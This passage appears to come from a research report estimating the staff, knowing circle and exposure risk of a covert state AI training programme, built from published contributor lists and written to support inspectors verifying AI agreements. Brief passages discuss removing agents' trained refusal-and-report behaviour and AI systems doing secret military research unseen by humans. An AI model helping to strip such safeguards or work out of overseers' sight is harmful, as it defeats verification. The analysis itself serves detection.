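The commercial figures come from Meta and DeepSeek, which publish lists of contributors and enough detail to estimate compute. Meta released Llama 2 in the same year as Falcon-180B. *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 leaders, 28 core contributors and 27 others. Its successor, Llama 3, has more than 500 named contributors, and its largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek lists its contributors in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

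The first seven models in the table are state-backed and the last five are commercial. All the compute figures come from the formula. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer. Its compute figure is based on the higher number, so it may be somewhat too high.

| Model | Date | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Core team | Listed people | Whom the list covers | Listed people per 10^24 FLOP |
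|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 0.39 | About 7 | About 390 | Everyone credited in an open research workshop | 1,000 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 3.8 | 8 to 14 | 14 | Authors, sorted by task | 3.7 |
| AuroraGPT-7B | By 2025 | 0.084 | Not published | 29 | Names from talks and staff pages | 345 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.3 | 17, plus 3 leads | 102 | Everyone, including advisers and computing-centre staff | 16 |
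| K-EXAONE | January 2026 | 1.5 | 17 | 65 | Core and other contributors | 43 |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | 1.1 | 39 | 52 | Core and other contributors, without partner organisations | 47 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 1.6 | Not separated | 43 | Everyone, sorted by job | 27 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 0.84 | 28, plus 13 leaders | 68 | Leaders, core and other contributors | 81 |
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | 38 | Listed separately | More than 500 | People who met a minimum share of the project's length | At least 13 |
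| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | Not separated | 197 | 150 in research and engineering, 31 annotators, 18 in business and compliance (two names appear twice) | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 9.7 | Not separated | 318 | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 4.3 | Not separated | About 590 | About 465 in research and engineering, 126 in business and compliance | About 140 |

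Meta gives the clearest counting rule. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) defines a core contributor as someone who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project's length, and an ordinary contributor as someone who did so for at least a fifth. Even if all 500 people had worked full-time for only a fifth of the project, their work would equal that of 100 people for the whole project. A student who supplied one dataset to Apertus would probably not have qualified for Meta's list.

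DeepSeek's categories are less stable. Three of the people it called data annotators in 2024 seem to have moved to "business and compliance" by the V4 list. Six names moved from research and engineering to business and compliance between V4 and V4.1. Some of them may have changed jobs, but a reader comparing only category totals would miss the moves. The overall list also nearly doubled in the three months between those two reports. DeepSeek may have hired very quickly or started crediting people it had previously left out.

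Other companies count contributors differently. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) puts all of Google's contributors in one alphabetical list, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Nearly 90 names fall under the letters A to H. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) names 64 core contributors to an Alibaba model that interprets images. It also acknowledges seven supporting teams but names only their leaders. If each team had ten members, the total would be more than twice the number of core contributors.

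A company's total headcount is an even worse guide to the size of its training team. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, many times the 287 whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4, but their staff also sell and support products, negotiate for data centres, deal with governments and work on several models at once.

### People per unit of compute

The number of people per unit of compute is an unreliable way to compare teams that trained models of different sizes, because it depends on who is counted. Falcon-180B had 3.7 people per 10^24 FLOP. Apertus had 16 if all 102 names are counted, about four times as many as Falcon, but only 3.2 if the count is limited to the core team and the three leads. For BLOOM, the ratio is 1,000 with everyone in the workshop and about 18 with only the employees who prepared and ran the training.

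The ratio also falls as runs grow, even when nothing about the team changes. The same 14 people trained all three Falcon models, which gives 222 people per 10^24 FLOP for Falcon-7B, 58 for Falcon-40B and 3.7 for Falcon-180B. The team had to write its training software and clean its data once, whatever the size of the model. A simple way to express this is to split the team into a fixed part and a part that grows with compute:

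people ÷ compute = F ÷ C + v

F is the number of people a project needs regardless of size, C is the compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, and v is the number of extra people needed per additional unit. When C is small, F ÷ C dominates and the ratio of people to compute is very high. As C grows, the ratio falls towards v.

DeepSeek's lists can be used to test this model because one company wrote all three. Between V3 and V4-Pro, the number of researchers and engineers rose from 150 to 270, while compute rose from 3.3 to 9.7 units. Those two points give an F of about 89 and a v of about 19. With these values, V4.1-Flash, at 4.3 units, should have needed about 170 researchers and engineers, but DeepSeek listed about 465.

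The fixed part had evidently grown, or the company had changed its rule for listing people. Either way, the ratio is not a reliable way to predict how many people a larger run would need. Falcon's ratio would predict about 140 people for Llama 3, the full Apertus list about 600, and DeepSeek-V3's list nearly 2,300. Meta named more than 500. The Apertus figure is fairly close, probably by luck, because the Swiss counted students and advisers, while Meta counted people who had spent months on the model.

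### Falcon-180B and DeepSeek-V3 at equal compute

Comparing two models trained with similar amounts of compute avoids the problem with the ratio. Falcon-180B took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24. The Falcon paper lists 14 names, while the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 197, or 150 without annotators and business staff.

Part of the gap exists because the two lists cover different jobs. Falcon's team rented its chips from Amazon, while DeepSeek used its own cluster, so DeepSeek's list probably includes people who maintained the machines. If Falcon's list also included 15 technicians, as many as the Swiss computing centre had on the Apertus list, and the 15 annotators who rated Falcon's answers, it would have 44 people, still less than a quarter of DeepSeek's total.

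Much of the remaining difference comes from research. Almazrouei and colleagues deliberately used proven methods and avoided radical changes to the standard design. DeepSeek's engineers changed much more. They compressed the data that the model keeps in memory while it reads, found a new way to spread work evenly among the model's specialised parts, and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise. They also wrote software that lets the chips calculate while they exchange data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, nobody had previously shown that 8-bit training worked for such a large model.

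DeepSeek also did more after pretraining. Its post-training used only 5,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours in the final training budget, or 0.2%. An inspector who estimated staff from compute would greatly underestimate the people needed for that stage, because DeepSeek's researchers had to collect example answers, build scoring methods and transfer reasoning skills from another DeepSeek model, R1. The budget also leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments, which needed staff too.

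The extra labour produced a much better model for its date. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well on standard tests as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading commercial models of 2024. The comparison with Falcon is slightly unfair because DeepSeek's team started later and could learn from another year and a half of published research, though that should have reduced the number of people it needed.

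State backing doesn't in itself make a team small. Llama 2 took 0.84 × 10^24 FLOP to train and lists 68 names, while the three South Korean models in the table took between 1.1 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and list 43 to 65. They are much closer to Llama 2 in team size than Falcon is to DeepSeek-V3. The Korean models are state-backed too, but companies built them and planned to offer them to customers.

### The distance to the frontier

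Apertus took more compute than any other state-backed model in the table. Llama 3 took six times as much a year earlier. The leading American companies no longer publish their compute, but the size of their clusters gives a rough idea. The American company xAI built one with 100,000 H100s in 2024. If such a cluster ran at half its peak speed for 100 days, it would perform:

100,000 × 5 × 10^14 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP

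That is nearly 70 times the compute used to train Apertus. The estimate depends on an assumed run length, but companies have since built larger clusters, so the gap between the largest state-backed run and the current frontier is probably at least that wide. The gap was narrower in 2023, when Almazrouei and colleagues estimated that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones in pretraining compute.

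Capability doesn't follow pretraining compute very closely, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only about 1.5 times as much compute as Apertus, and its developers put it three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. Part of the difference comes from its design, which activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and so gives it the benefit of a very large model with less compute. Part comes from post-training, which the formula leaves out and for which DeepSeek used the same specialist method as Upstage and Motif.

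The state programmes therefore have much less compute than the American leaders, and they get less out of what they have than DeepSeek does. More chips would help with the first problem, but using compute well takes experienced researchers, and DeepSeek has kept most of its own. Nearly 130 of the 150 researchers and engineers on the V3 list appear again on the V4 list, including six marked as having left the company. Apertus, by contrast, kept fewer than half of its names from one version to the next.

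### Why the state teams are smaller

Less compute is the easiest explanation to reject. Llama 2 used less than a quarter of Falcon-180B's compute but lists nearly five times as many names. DeepSeek's list grew by about 270 people between V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, while compute fell by more than half. A shortage of chips could limit a team indirectly, because researchers who can't run experiments have little to do. But OpenEuroLLM's budget would pay for about 100 full-time staff, although the project waited most of a year for its main grant of computing time. If anything, the shortage has left the project with more people than it needed for its runs.

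**Limited post-training and product work** has much better support. Post-training now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers must build the tasks, the scoring and the software that runs thousands of attempts at once. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, credits 14 people with the design, infrastructure and methods for training the base model and 16 with the infrastructure and methods for post-training. Only Tyler Romero is in both groups. Post-training therefore needed an almost entirely separate team, even before counting the people who prepared its data.

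The newest K2 report shows the same change within a single family of models. Tang and colleagues had 12 core contributors on pretraining data in 2025, seven on data for a later stage and eight on fine-tuning. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 on pretraining data, 17 on the middle stage and 30 on post-training data. The pretraining group stayed about the same size, and most of the new names worked on the stages after pretraining, which Falcon's team had mostly postponed.

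DeepSeek's recent growth fits this explanation too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the team kept its existing post-training methods and worked on producing more data, tasks and practice environments. The team also added images to the model's training and cut the memory needed to serve long conversations to about a quarter of what a previous model used, which saves money only if many people use the model. DeepSeek's business and compliance staff rose from 9% of the names for V3 to 21% for V4.1-Flash. SK Telecom lists three such people among the 43 for A.X K2, although, as a telephone company, it has many others it could call on.

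Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because some state programmes do a lot of it. Apertus had 35 people on post-training, nearly three times as many as on pretraining. But the Swiss project has no commercial product, so it doesn't have the work of making a model cheap and reliable for millions of users.

**Reusing open software and data** has reduced the number of people any developer needs, including a state starting today, but it doesn't distinguish state teams from commercial ones. Falcon's team built most of its own tools and was still the smallest, while the Apertus team borrowed more and lists many more people. Commercial developers also borrow. DeepSeek-V4's engineers used Muon, a published optimiser, and an openly available language for programming chips.

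**Buying labour from suppliers** explains a modest part of the gap. The Falcon-180B and DeepSeek-V3 lists differ by 183 names, and the 30 technicians and annotators in the comparison above would account for about a sixth of that. To account for the rest, Amazon would have needed to assign well over a hundred people to Falcon, which is very unlikely for a customer of a managed service. Commercial lists such as GPT-4's also seem to leave out suppliers.

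Lower pay is a poor explanation for small teams. A fixed budget covers more people when salaries are low, and the projects that rely on doctoral and master's students do list many contributors. Pay may explain why some people leave, perhaps including Falcon's three pretraining engineers, but none of the technical reports gives salaries. Turnover at Apertus is weak evidence about pay because students leave when they graduate, whatever they earn.

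The evidence therefore suggests that the teams differ in size because they do different work. State teams have mostly trained one model with known methods and then published it. The commercial teams in the table also invented new methods, did more post-training and prepared their models for customers. Omitted suppliers and different counting rules make the gap look larger than it is.

### From a small team to a frontier model

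Falcon invites an argument that would worry any inspector. If 14 people could train one of the best models in the world in 2023, a state might train a frontier model today with a team small enough to hide. The argument has four premises:

1. Fourteen people trained Falcon-180B, which was among the best models of its day.
2. Those 14 people did nearly all the work that the model required.
3. A much larger run needs many more chips but few more people.
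4. Apart from the larger run, a frontier model now requires no work that Falcon's team didn't do.

If all four were true, a team of about 14 could train a frontier model, provided it had the chips.

The claim about Falcon's quality is roughly right, but Almazrouei and colleagues had incomplete information about its main rivals because OpenAI and Google had not published full details of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 Large.

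Crediting the 14 with nearly all the work is less accurate, because they had help from Amazon, the annotators and the earlier project, Noor. A state that did everything itself would need perhaps 40 or 50 people to repeat the project, not counting administrators. That is still a small team, so the argument still holds.

The premise that larger runs need few extra people is plausible for pretraining. DeepSeek's engineers never had to return to an earlier saved copy of V3, and the run took less than two months. Meta trained the larger Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but software handled all but three problems without significant manual work. However, Meta had a large staff to write that software. The biggest cluster that any small team in the table used had 4,096 chips, and nobody has shown that 14 people could run a cluster of 100,000.

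The argument fails because a frontier model does require other kinds of work. Falcon's team did little post-training, although in several of the projects more people now work on it than on pretraining. A team that repeated Falcon's work with 100 times the compute would get a very knowledgeable text predictor, but would still have to teach it to write software or carry out long tasks. Those abilities are a large part of what makes a current frontier model useful or dangerous.

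A separate objection is that the state-backed models trailed the frontier. GPT-4 was better than Falcon-180B, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues compare Apertus mainly with other open models. A team that follows others has an easier task because it knows which designs work, can download good datasets, and can train on text generated by stronger models. It also avoids paying for most of the failed experiments that led to a new method. On this view, the state programmes show only how many people it takes to repeat existing work.

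Small commercial teams have shown that a developer can get close to the frontier without thousands of employees. In 2024, DeepSeek matched leading American models on many tests with 150 researchers and engineers, and it introduced several methods that other developers later copied. In 2026, with 270, it came within months of the frontier. V4.1-Flash's developers report that it matches closed frontier models on most tests, though it still trails them on difficult scientific tasks.

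But DeepSeek-V3's team of 150 was "small" in a different sense, since it was more than ten times the size of Falcon's list. The company had also already tested the main parts of the design on V2, and most of the team stayed together for the next model. A state that hired 150 capable engineers would not start with that shared experience. By the time DeepSeek matched the frontier on most tests, it listed about 465 researchers and engineers.

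Abu Dhabi showed that a few dozen people with good suppliers and enough chips can pretrain a model at Falcon's scale. DeepSeek showed that 150 to 300 experienced researchers and engineers can build one that is a few months behind the leaders, although the company may not have listed everyone who helped. No state programme has yet shown that it can do the same, and no team of 14 has come close since 2023.

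## How many people a covert state programme would need

No government has published a staff list for a covert AI programme, so an estimate has to start from the open programmes and adjust for differences in the work. It also has to assume a number of chips, because running a large cluster takes many people who don't work on the model. A programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need an estimated 50 to 300 technical staff, with a middle figure of about 140, and 170 to 960 people in total. The ranges are wide because several of the inputs are guesses.

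### The assumed number of chips

The figure of 500,000 comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, and is meant primarily as a recommendation, not a prediction. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25%.

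The project's own range is much wider. Comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further research, quote an estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is an 80% interval, and the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any allowance for detection. If the world total is 200 million, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, so 500,000 is towards the low end. According to the post, many on the team "had different intuitions" about covert projects, and "substantial uncertainty" remains. All these figures are for chips rather than staff.

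Current chip records suggest that 500,000 is possible but large. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. They could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. If those million chips were each as fast as an H100, the assumed programme would hold half of them.

A cluster of 500,000 H100s running for 100 days at half its peak speed would perform about 2.2 × 10^27 operations, over 300 times as many as training Apertus took. No open state-backed team has done a training run close to that size, so any estimate of the staff it would need is an extrapolation.

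The programme would also have to run for years. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that a project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors failed to find would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing makes AI-driven progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

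A much smaller programme might also matter, depending on what other countries are doing. In the discussion of the scenario's release, a member of the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage while legal development continued, but might give a considerable one if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry. A critic thought neither government would try in that case, because both would fear the technology.

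### The technical team

The low case is an experienced team that repeats published methods. In the middle case the team also does some research of its own, and in the high case it tries to keep up with the leading companies.

| Technical work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core team of an open programme | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Publication, extra languages and product work | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Post-training | +15 | +50 | +110 |
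| Cluster software and suppliers' engineers | +20 | +40 | +80 |
| New research | 0 | +30 | +75 |
| Technical team | 50 | 142 | 300 |

The starting figures roughly match the core teams of the open programmes, from Falcon's (8 to 14 people) to Upstage's (39).

A covert programme would not need to write a public report, cover dozens of languages or prepare a product for customers. Dropping this work would save few people, because most of those who do it were never in the core team. All five people who wrote the Falcon paper had other jobs on the project. The saving would be much larger for a company like DeepSeek, which has many business and compliance staff.

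Post-training adds far more people than those cuts remove. The low figure is close to the 16 people who built Olmo 3's post-training methods. Adding K2-Horizon's 30 data workers gives 46, which is close to the middle figure. The high figure is a guess at how many people it would take to build practice tasks for programming, science and long assignments at once.

Open programmes also relied on engineers from suppliers such as Amazon, HPE and Intel. A covert programme might have to employ such people itself. It would also need engineers to make several hundred thousand chips work together, whereas the largest cluster in any open state programme had 4,096. The 20, 40 and 80 in this row are rough estimates. Public software and datasets add no staff, because a covert team could use them as freely as an open one.

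DeepSeek provides the best check on the totals. Its research and engineering lists include 150 people for V3 and 270 for V4-Pro, and both figures fall between the middle and high cases. Baker and colleagues say large-scale AI development involves "typically hundreds" of people, and they count 222 core contributors to Llama 3.

The low case, 50 people, has the weakest support. SK Telecom and Upstage listed about that many, but they used far smaller clusters and their models trailed the frontier. An inspector should expect a team of 50 to train a useful model but probably waste much of its chips' capacity.

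### Staff for the site and for security

The 419 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,000 chips give a way to estimate how many technicians a large cluster needs. At the same rate, 500,000 chips would have:

419 ÷ 54 × (500,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 242 interruptions a day

Software can restart the job, but somebody still has to repair or replace the broken part. Suppose each interruption leads to two hours of repair work and each technician works 220 eight-hour days a year:

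242 × 2 × 365 ÷ (220 × 8) ≈ 100 technicians

If the programme used newer chips, each as powerful as 2.5 H100s, it would have only 200,000 of them and need about 40 technicians. If each repair took four hours, it would need 200 technicians. The real number could be higher or lower than these estimates, because some interruptions need no repair and some faults need repair without stopping the job.

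The electrical and cooling equipment needs attention day and night. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, network and cooling is included, so 500,000 would draw about 700 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. Filling one post around the clock takes five people:

3 shifts × 365 ÷ 220 ≈ 5

The estimate assumes 6, 12 or 24 such posts for power, cooling and the network, and 6, 16 or 40 for guards.

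| Staff | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical team | 50 | 142 | 300 |
| Repair of chips and servers | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Power, cooling and network | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Guards | 30 | 80 | 200 |
| Vetting, monitoring and counterintelligence | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Management, finance and purchasing | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Whole programme | 170 | 442 | 960 |

The number of security staff needed depends on which opponents the state expects to face. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the strongest cyber-espionage organisations as having more than 1,000 personnel, including hackers, surveillance experts and people who recruit agents. Against such an opponent, even 80 counterintelligence staff might be too few. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence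 professionals and executives of data-centre builders, and concluded that setting up and securing a national project "wouldn't be easy". Few of these specialists' skills are represented on any model's author list.

The table leaves out construction workers and the people who make the chips. If the state built a new site, construction workers could easily outnumber everyone else combined for a year or two. Baker and colleagues expect an undeclared data centre to need more accomplices than an ordinary one.

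A programme with only 10,000 H100-equivalents would need far fewer people at its site, and a little over 90 in total. The repair formula gives two technicians. Two posts for equipment and two for guards would take 20 people, and vetting and management perhaps another 20. The low case's technical team adds 50. In 100 days at half speed, the chips would still perform 4.3 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than it took to train Llama 3 405B.

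In the low case, cutting the number of chips fiftyfold removes less than half the staff. So an inspector can't assume that a small cluster has a small team, or the reverse.

### The knowing circle

The knowing circle excludes staff who never learn the programme's purpose but includes officials who work outside the programme. The shares in this table are assumptions, and they are higher for technical staff because it is hard to train a large model for months without working out roughly what it is.

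| People who know the programme's purpose | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical team | 40 (80%) | 128 (90%) | 300 (all) |
| Site, security and office staff | 12 (10%) | 60 (20%) | 264 (40%) |
| Officials outside the programme | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Knowing circle | 62 | 213 | 614 |

In the high case, nearly half of the people who know are neither researchers nor officials. Technicians are useful to an inspector even when they don't know what the chips are for, because they know how many there are and where. If the site is missing from the state's declaration, that information alone would be evidence of a violation.

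Turnover increases the number of people who have known about the programme. If a tenth of those who know leave each year and the state replaces them, the middle case has 213 people who know at any moment, but about 430 who have known at some point in ten years. Estimates of the chance of exposure should use the larger number, because former staff can still talk.

### Three secret state programmes

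The Manhattan Project, the usual comparison for a secret state effort, had a peak workforce of nearly 129,000 according to AI Frontiers, almost 300 times the middle estimate. But most of them built and ran factories for bomb material. The AI counterpart to those factories is the chip industry, which already exists and which the covert programme wouldn't have to staff.

The share who knew the project's purpose is more useful. *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. Even the larger group is less than 1% of the peak workforce. In the middle case above, the number of people who know the purpose is nearly half the number of staff. That seems high by comparison, but machine learning engineers usually need to know what they are building, whereas uranium workers could run their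 machines without knowing what they produced.

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was closer in size to the estimate. President F. W. de Klerk revealed in 1993 that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them. The physicist David Albright, who later studied the programme, estimated that it employed about 100 people at the state arms company Armscor in the early 1980s, some 40 of whom worked directly on the weapons. By 1989 it employed about 300. Roughly half worked on the weapons, and most of the rest worked in support and security.

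Armscor's total was therefore between the low and middle estimates for much of the decade, and its technical share of 40 to 50% was somewhat above the table's figure of about 30%. The count leaves out the separate organisation that enriched the uranium, just as the AI estimate leaves out the chip factories. South Africa's bombs used a simple design that American scientists had worked out in the 1940s, so the programme is best compared with a state that repeats known methods and is weak evidence about one trying to reach the frontier.

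Of the three, only the Arabic language model project at Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, involved training a model. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the *Guardian*, found that the army set up a dedicated team after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. At first the team made little progress. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let the model run on the army's offline system, and existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects.

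The unit had plenty of text but too little expertise, so after October 2023 it recruited language model specialists from private companies as reservists, including some who worked at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, co-head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees took part during their reserve duty. One security source said these recruits brought knowledge that had been "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide".

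According to another source, the model trained on 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from intercepted conversations between Palestinians, a practice human rights groups condemned. The model's size isn't public, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, for example, would take 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of what AuroraGPT-7B needed. A run like that fits on a small cluster, and finding experienced staff evidently took more effort than finding chips.

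The project became public largely because Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as its lead, described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* calls him a former military intelligence technologist. Three security sources later confirmed the model's existence to the journalists. None of them gave a headcount, so the case is no test of the estimate's totals, but it does show where one state found the people it lacked. The project also wasn't a true covert programme, since Israel was breaking no AI treaty and had less reason to stop its staff from talking.

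### Vetting and the supply of researchers

The estimate so far has assumed that the state can hire whomever it needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of people with the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture at hundreds to thousands. A covert programme can use only the ones who pass its checks and agree to join:

available experts = experts in the country × share who pass vetting × share who accept

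As an invented example, suppose a large country has 2,000 experts, half of them pass vetting, and a fifth of those agree to join. The programme can choose from 200 people, enough for the middle case but not the high one. With the same shares, a country with 300 experts would have 30, fewer than the low case needs. But much of the technical team doesn't need rare skills, since good software engineers can build data tools and test environments. A shortage of experts is therefore more likely to make a programme slow or mediocre than to prevent it.

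Vetting would be especially difficult for the United States. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally came from China, and argues that the government probably could not complete background checks on many of them. Ordinary checks can take months or years. A Chinese programme would have less trouble vetting its own nationals, but it would have to do without researchers who have settled abroad.

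Some people who pass vetting will still refuse to join. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, expected top engineers to choose a start-up over moving to rural North Dakota for a secret project. Others may object to the work itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that people inside a secret training run may worry about the danger, which gives them a reason to report it. A state therefore has to judge its recruits' opinions as well as their finances and foreign contacts.

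Inspectors can shrink the pool further. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project to find researchers willing to join. Researchers who know about such operations will see a genuine offer as riskier. The paper also suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organisations most likely to do restricted research, because AI work leaves few physical traces apart from its data centres and chips. The Unit 8200 case supports that approach, since the recruits came from a few well-known employers.

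Vetting narrows the pool of candidates only so far. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that the strictest protection would affect only small groups working directly on frontier models. Most work in a laboratory doesn't require access to a model's full parameters. A state that applied the heaviest checks to 30 people and lighter ones to the rest could fill its posts faster, but it would have to trust more people it knew less about.

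### AI agents in place of engineers

AI agents reduce the number of engineers a programme has to find. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. A team of people would once have needed many months.

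Some parts of a training programme, such as Argonne's work to adapt its training software to Intel's chips, resemble that job. In such work the old program shows what the new one should do, and an agent can test each piece within minutes. Cleaning data and building automatically scored exercises are also mostly software work. Agents could therefore save the most labour in post-training and cluster software, the two largest additions to the technical team in the middle case.

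The training run itself is harder for agents. There is no correct version of a new model to compare with the one being trained. A poor choice of data may show up only after weeks of training, and each attempt to find the cause can tie up thousands of chips. Some faults are in cables and memory, which a program can locate but not replace. Sumner's project shows that one person can supervise a huge amount of coding when mistakes are easy to find, but not that one person could decide how to use a cluster for months.

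Suppose agents do half the work in post-training and cluster software, and a quarter of the work of the core team and the researchers. The middle case's technical team falls from 142 to 84:

(22 + 30) × 0.75 + (50 + 40) × 0.5 = 84

That is a cut of about 40%. The whole programme shrinks by only 13%, from 442 people to 384, because it still needs the guards, technicians and managers. With the same shares as before, the knowing circle drops from 213 to 161. Agents would make it easier to find enough experts for the programme, but would not make it much smaller.

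The published lists don't yet clearly show that AI agents are reducing team sizes. SK Telecom's list shrank during 2026, but LG's and DeepSeek's grew sharply. Developers may be using agents to do more work rather than to cut staff. A covert programme short of recruits would have a stronger reason to use them to keep its team small. *Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the number of researchers at leading companies, excluding product and business staff, as one sign of how far AI has replaced researchers. Inspectors could use those counts too, since a fall at open companies would be a reason to lower their estimate of how many people a hidden programme needs.

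A covert team may not be able to use the best agents. Unit 8200 asked OpenAI for a model that would run inside its own closed network, and OpenAI refused. A state can run a downloadable model on its own machines, but the strongest models cannot be downloaded. Baker and colleagues also say developers could be required to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A covert team would then need someone to remove that behaviour, which adds another person who knows about the programme.

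Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes AI systems doing secret military research without any human workers who might report it. But if agents replaced all but ten of the technical staff, the programme in the middle case would still employ 310 people, unless robots also did the repairs and guarding.

A large country with many researchers who can pass vetting could already staff the middle case, and AI agents might cut the technical team it needs to 80 to 140 people. Agents matter more for a small country, because they could bring the required team closer to the few dozen experts it has. Inspectors who have ruled out such a country for lack of researchers should review that judgement every year.

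## How team size affects the chance of exposure

Everyone who knows about a covert programme might reveal it, so a larger team should be harder to hide. A simple model shows how much harder. Suppose each of N people has the same chance p of exposing the secret in any one year, and nobody's behaviour affects anyone else's. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. For the secret to last t years, all N people have to keep quiet in every one of them, so:

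chance of exposure within t years = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

With p = 0.1%, a team of 100 has a 39% chance of exposure over five years, because the chance of no exposure is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. The 0.1% is a round number for illustration. The table compares it with the lowest and highest values that *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) calculated from three real scandals.

| People who know (N) | Grimes's lowest p (0.0004%) | Grimes's highest p (0.0245%) | p = 0.1% |
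|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 12% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 71% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 18% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The estimated chance of exposure depends at least as much on p, the yearly chance that any one person exposes the programme, as on team size. If 213 people know about a covert programme, which is the middle estimate, the chance of exposure within five years is 66% with p = 0.1% and 0.4% with Grimes's lowest value of p.

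The difference determines how much an inspector can learn from hearing nothing. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a programme of this size exists, then hears nothing about one for five years. If p is 0.1%, the inspector should lower that estimate to about 8%. If p is Grimes's lowest value, the estimate should stay at almost exactly 20%.

### Three scandals and their headcounts

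Grimes wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, that would require hundreds of thousands of people to keep quiet. To estimate p, he used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users through PRISM, the US Public Health Service's withholding of penicillin from African-American men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards to p.

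| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

The 30,000 people are the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. Grimes deliberately used high headcounts to make p as low as possible, because he wanted to show that even very discreet conspirators would fail. But an inspector needs a realistic value. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, p was a hundred times higher, and the five-year chance of exposure for a knowing circle of 213 rises from 0.4% to 35%. Grimes's lowest p was calculated from an agency's whole staff, so it is a mistake to apply it to a knowing circle.

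His data can also give an estimate that doesn't require guessing how many people knew. A secret with an even chance of lasting six years has a 44% chance of coming out within five, and one with an even chance of lasting 25 years has a 13% chance. But these figures can't show whether a smaller team would have kept the secret longer.

### The criticism and the reply

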